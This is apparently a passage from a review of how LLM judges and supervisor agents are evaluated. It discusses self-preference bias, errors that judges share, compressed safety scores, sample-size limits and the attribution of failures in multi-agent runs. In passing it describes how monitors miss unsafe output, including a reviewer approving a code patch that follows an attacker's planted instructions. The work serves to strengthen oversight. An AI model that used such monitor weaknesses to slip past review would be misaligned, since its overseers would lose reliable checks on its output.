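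*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's measured bias toward its own model family depends on the comparison used. The study collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models. When it compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen seemed strongly biased (16 points) and Yi seemed unbiased. But Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's were worse, which skewed this comparison. When the study instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

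The bias also varies between tasks. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. By contrast, *CAREBench* found no strong tendency for judges to favour models from their own family.

How the program presents work to a supervisor may matter more than which model wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate their own actions, either in a new conversation or in the one where they had produced them. In a test on code patches, the chance that a model scored a working patch above a broken one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the turn after it wrote the patch, and 0.89 in the same response. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that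 followed an attacker's planted instructions.

Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias. A developer can therefore avoid much of the bias by calling the supervisor separately and presenting the draft as input, even if both agents use the same model. The bias was weaker or absent when models rated other authors' work, so a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent only on a fixed set of examples will tend to overestimate how well it reviews its own work.

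### Errors that models share

A judge that shows no favouritism can still miss the same faults as the supervisor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

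Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in judges that chose the better of two responses. They convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors:

> equivalent independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel had ten judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was much more accurate, with each judge right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together far more often than independent judges would be, and their errors coincided at 7.7 times the rate expected if they were independent.

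Correlated errors matter when a judge evaluates a supervisor. Suppose a supervisor misses 100 of 1,000 unsafe drafts, and the text that reaches the user is then graded by a judge that also misses 10% of unsafe text overall. If their errors are independent, the judge finds 90 of the 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it finds about 40, and the supervisor's measured miss rate is less than half its true rate. Hossain and colleagues measured that correlation on general preferences, so it could be higher or lower for safety reviews.

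*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* seems to point the other way. It found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But overlap depends on how often the judges err. If two judges err independently, their errors overlap by about 5% when each is wrong on 10% of items and by about 18% when each is wrong on 30%. An overlap of 20% would therefore indicate strong dependence only in the first case.

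Giving agents different roles may not make them reason differently. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) prompted three copies of Qwen2.5-14B to act as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. Patel converted each agent's reasoning on 100 school maths problems into a vector that represents its meaning. The average cosine similarity between the agents' vectors was 0.888, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. By another measure, the three agents were as varied as 2.17 distinct agents.

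Those numbers do not show that the agents shared errors. Three texts about one maths problem will resemble each other even if the reasoning differs, and Patel acknowledges that the measure partly mixes similarity of topic with similarity of reasoning. The similarity also rose to 0.908 with a different conversion method. Running three unrelated models on the same problems would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared model.

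Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested error detection on 30 pieces of code and writing containing 150 planted faults. One review by the model that wrote the work plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the faults, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model. Song could not verify many of the same-model records, which weakens the comparison.

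A reviewer on the same model can still help if it has a narrower task or new evidence. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a verifier can compare several attempts, find where they disagree, and look up the disputed claim. This fits the results of the critic that ran its own tests on Terminal-Bench. But a mistake that appears in every attempt survives if the verifier never checks it. Changing the type of judge does not guarantee independence either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built for making decisions. Hidden tests, database records and blind human ratings are safer outcome measures.

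### Scores close to the maximum

A "role alignment" score measures how well an agent's text fits its role prompt. An agent prompted to check emotional safety can score 5 out of 5 for a careful, caring tone without ever rejecting a reply. An "appropriateness" score is closer to a measure of safety, but when most replies are ordinary, the average mostly reflects those rather than any unsafe ones.

Cho's appropriateness scores were all at least 4.80, which is compatible with a Responsible Agent that worked perfectly or did nothing. Suppose 2% of replies are unsafe and score 1, while the rest score 5. The average is 4.92. A perfect supervisor raises it to 5.00, and one that does nothing leaves it at 4.92. A random sample of 50 replies has a 36% chance of containing no unsafe ones, in which case both supervisors score 5.00. One unsafe reply in the sample would lower the average by 0.08, but so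 would a judge giving four safe replies a 4.

Scores are compressed in capability tests too. In Emde and colleagues' experiment, every combination of model and framework scored between 92% and 100% on a set of research tasks, and the best and worst models differed by only 3.8 points on average. On travel tasks, the same models differed by 23.6 points. Harder cases can reveal these differences. For a supervisor, a count of named failures is also more informative than an average score.

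### What zero failures in 50 replies can rule out

If *p* is the true share of unsafe replies, the chance of drawing 50 safe ones in a row is (1 − p)^50. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.058

The true rate could therefore be almost 6%, or 580 unsafe replies in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper limit. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 replies with no failures, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

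That calculation assumes a perfect judge. If the judge detects only half of the unsafe replies, zero reported failures in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 12%. The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent, but replies from the same conversation tend to be alike. If the 50 replies come from seven conversations and have a correlation of 0.2 within each, then by the same formula used for judges, they carry about as much information as 22 independent replies. The limit then rises to roughly 13%, even with a perfect judge.

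A reply counts as one observation, however many judges vote on it. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of comparisons showed a statistically significant difference when each vote was treated as separate evidence, but not when the results were analysed by test item.

Comparing two versions of a system takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe replies from 2% to 1%, a developer would need about 2,300 replies from each version. Testing a supervisor on planted failures takes far fewer. If it catches 25 of 50 unsafe drafts, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 37% to 63%, which is wide but enough to show that it catches a substantial share of them. The developer still needs ordinary replies to learn how often the failure occurs in use.

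### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

When a run fails, a developer needs to know what to fix. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method finds that exact step, and agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run.

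Researchers usually test failure-attribution methods on Who&When, a set of failed runs in which experts agreed on the responsible agent and step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 126 logs from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Bakish, Dudai and colleagues achieved the best recent accuracy in identifying the responsible step in the logs from automatically generated systems, in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In their method, one model maps how each output influenced later ones, and another follows the map back from the failure.

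| Study and logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Better models account for much of the progress. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of the generated logs when it read each log in one pass. The method came within three steps of the right one in 84% of those logs, which would save a person a lot of reading. The 29.3% is based on 17 of 58 logs, so the true figure could be between about 19% and 42%.

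There may be no single correct answer to what caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can defend several attributions for one failure, which single-label benchmarks do not allow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete log may support several causal explanations, and recommends choosing the earliest failure that the log supports rather than the last visible error.

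That recommendation is sensible for repairing content agents, but it tends to overlook supervisors' errors. If a content agent writes a dangerous dose at step 4 and a reviewer approves it at step 5, the mistake step is step 4, so a reviewer that approved every dangerous draft might never be blamed. For each failure, a developer should therefore also record whether a reviewer saw the error, what verdict it gave, and what the program did next.

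### The main studies compared

The table compares ten studies and deployed systems with these standards. An outcome measure counts as independent if it does not come from the supervisor, its model or a simulated user.

None of the ten studies fully meets all five standards. Safin and colleagues come closest, falling short only on the outcome measure. None of the health studies counts how many acceptable replies the reviewer wrongly stopped or changed, while most of the tool studies do count comparable errors. These errors are harder to count in counselling because a skilled person must judge whether a reply needed revision, whereas a tool-using agent's harmless task either succeeds or fails.

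| Study or system | Unsafe cases included | Supervisor removed | Intervention rate given | False blocks given | Independent outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho's Responsible Agent | No | No | No | No | No |
| PAIR-SAFE | Very few | Yes | Yes | No, but a clinician counted worse revisions | Partly: professionals rated single replies |
| EmoGuard | Yes | Yes | No: advice on a fixed schedule | No | No: simulated users' answers |
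| Tiered medical agents | Yes | Yes, whole and by tier | Escalations only | No | Partly: fixed answers on two of five benchmarks |
| Hagag and colleagues' monitor and guardian | Yes | Yes | Harmless runs only | Yes | Partly: LLM judge, checked against a person |
| Safin and colleagues' email system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: actions carried out, but labels shared with the policy |
| Guardian Agent Bench | Yes | Yes | No | Only if they caused a failure | No: one model guarded and graded |
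| QuadSentinel | Yes | Parts only | Yes | Yes | Partly: labelled tasks, not outcomes |
| Claude Code auto mode | Yes | Outside test only | Share of sessions at one company | Yes | Partly: people flagged the real cases |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Yes | Outside test only, together with other changes | Yes | No direct rate | Partly: compared with users' approvals |
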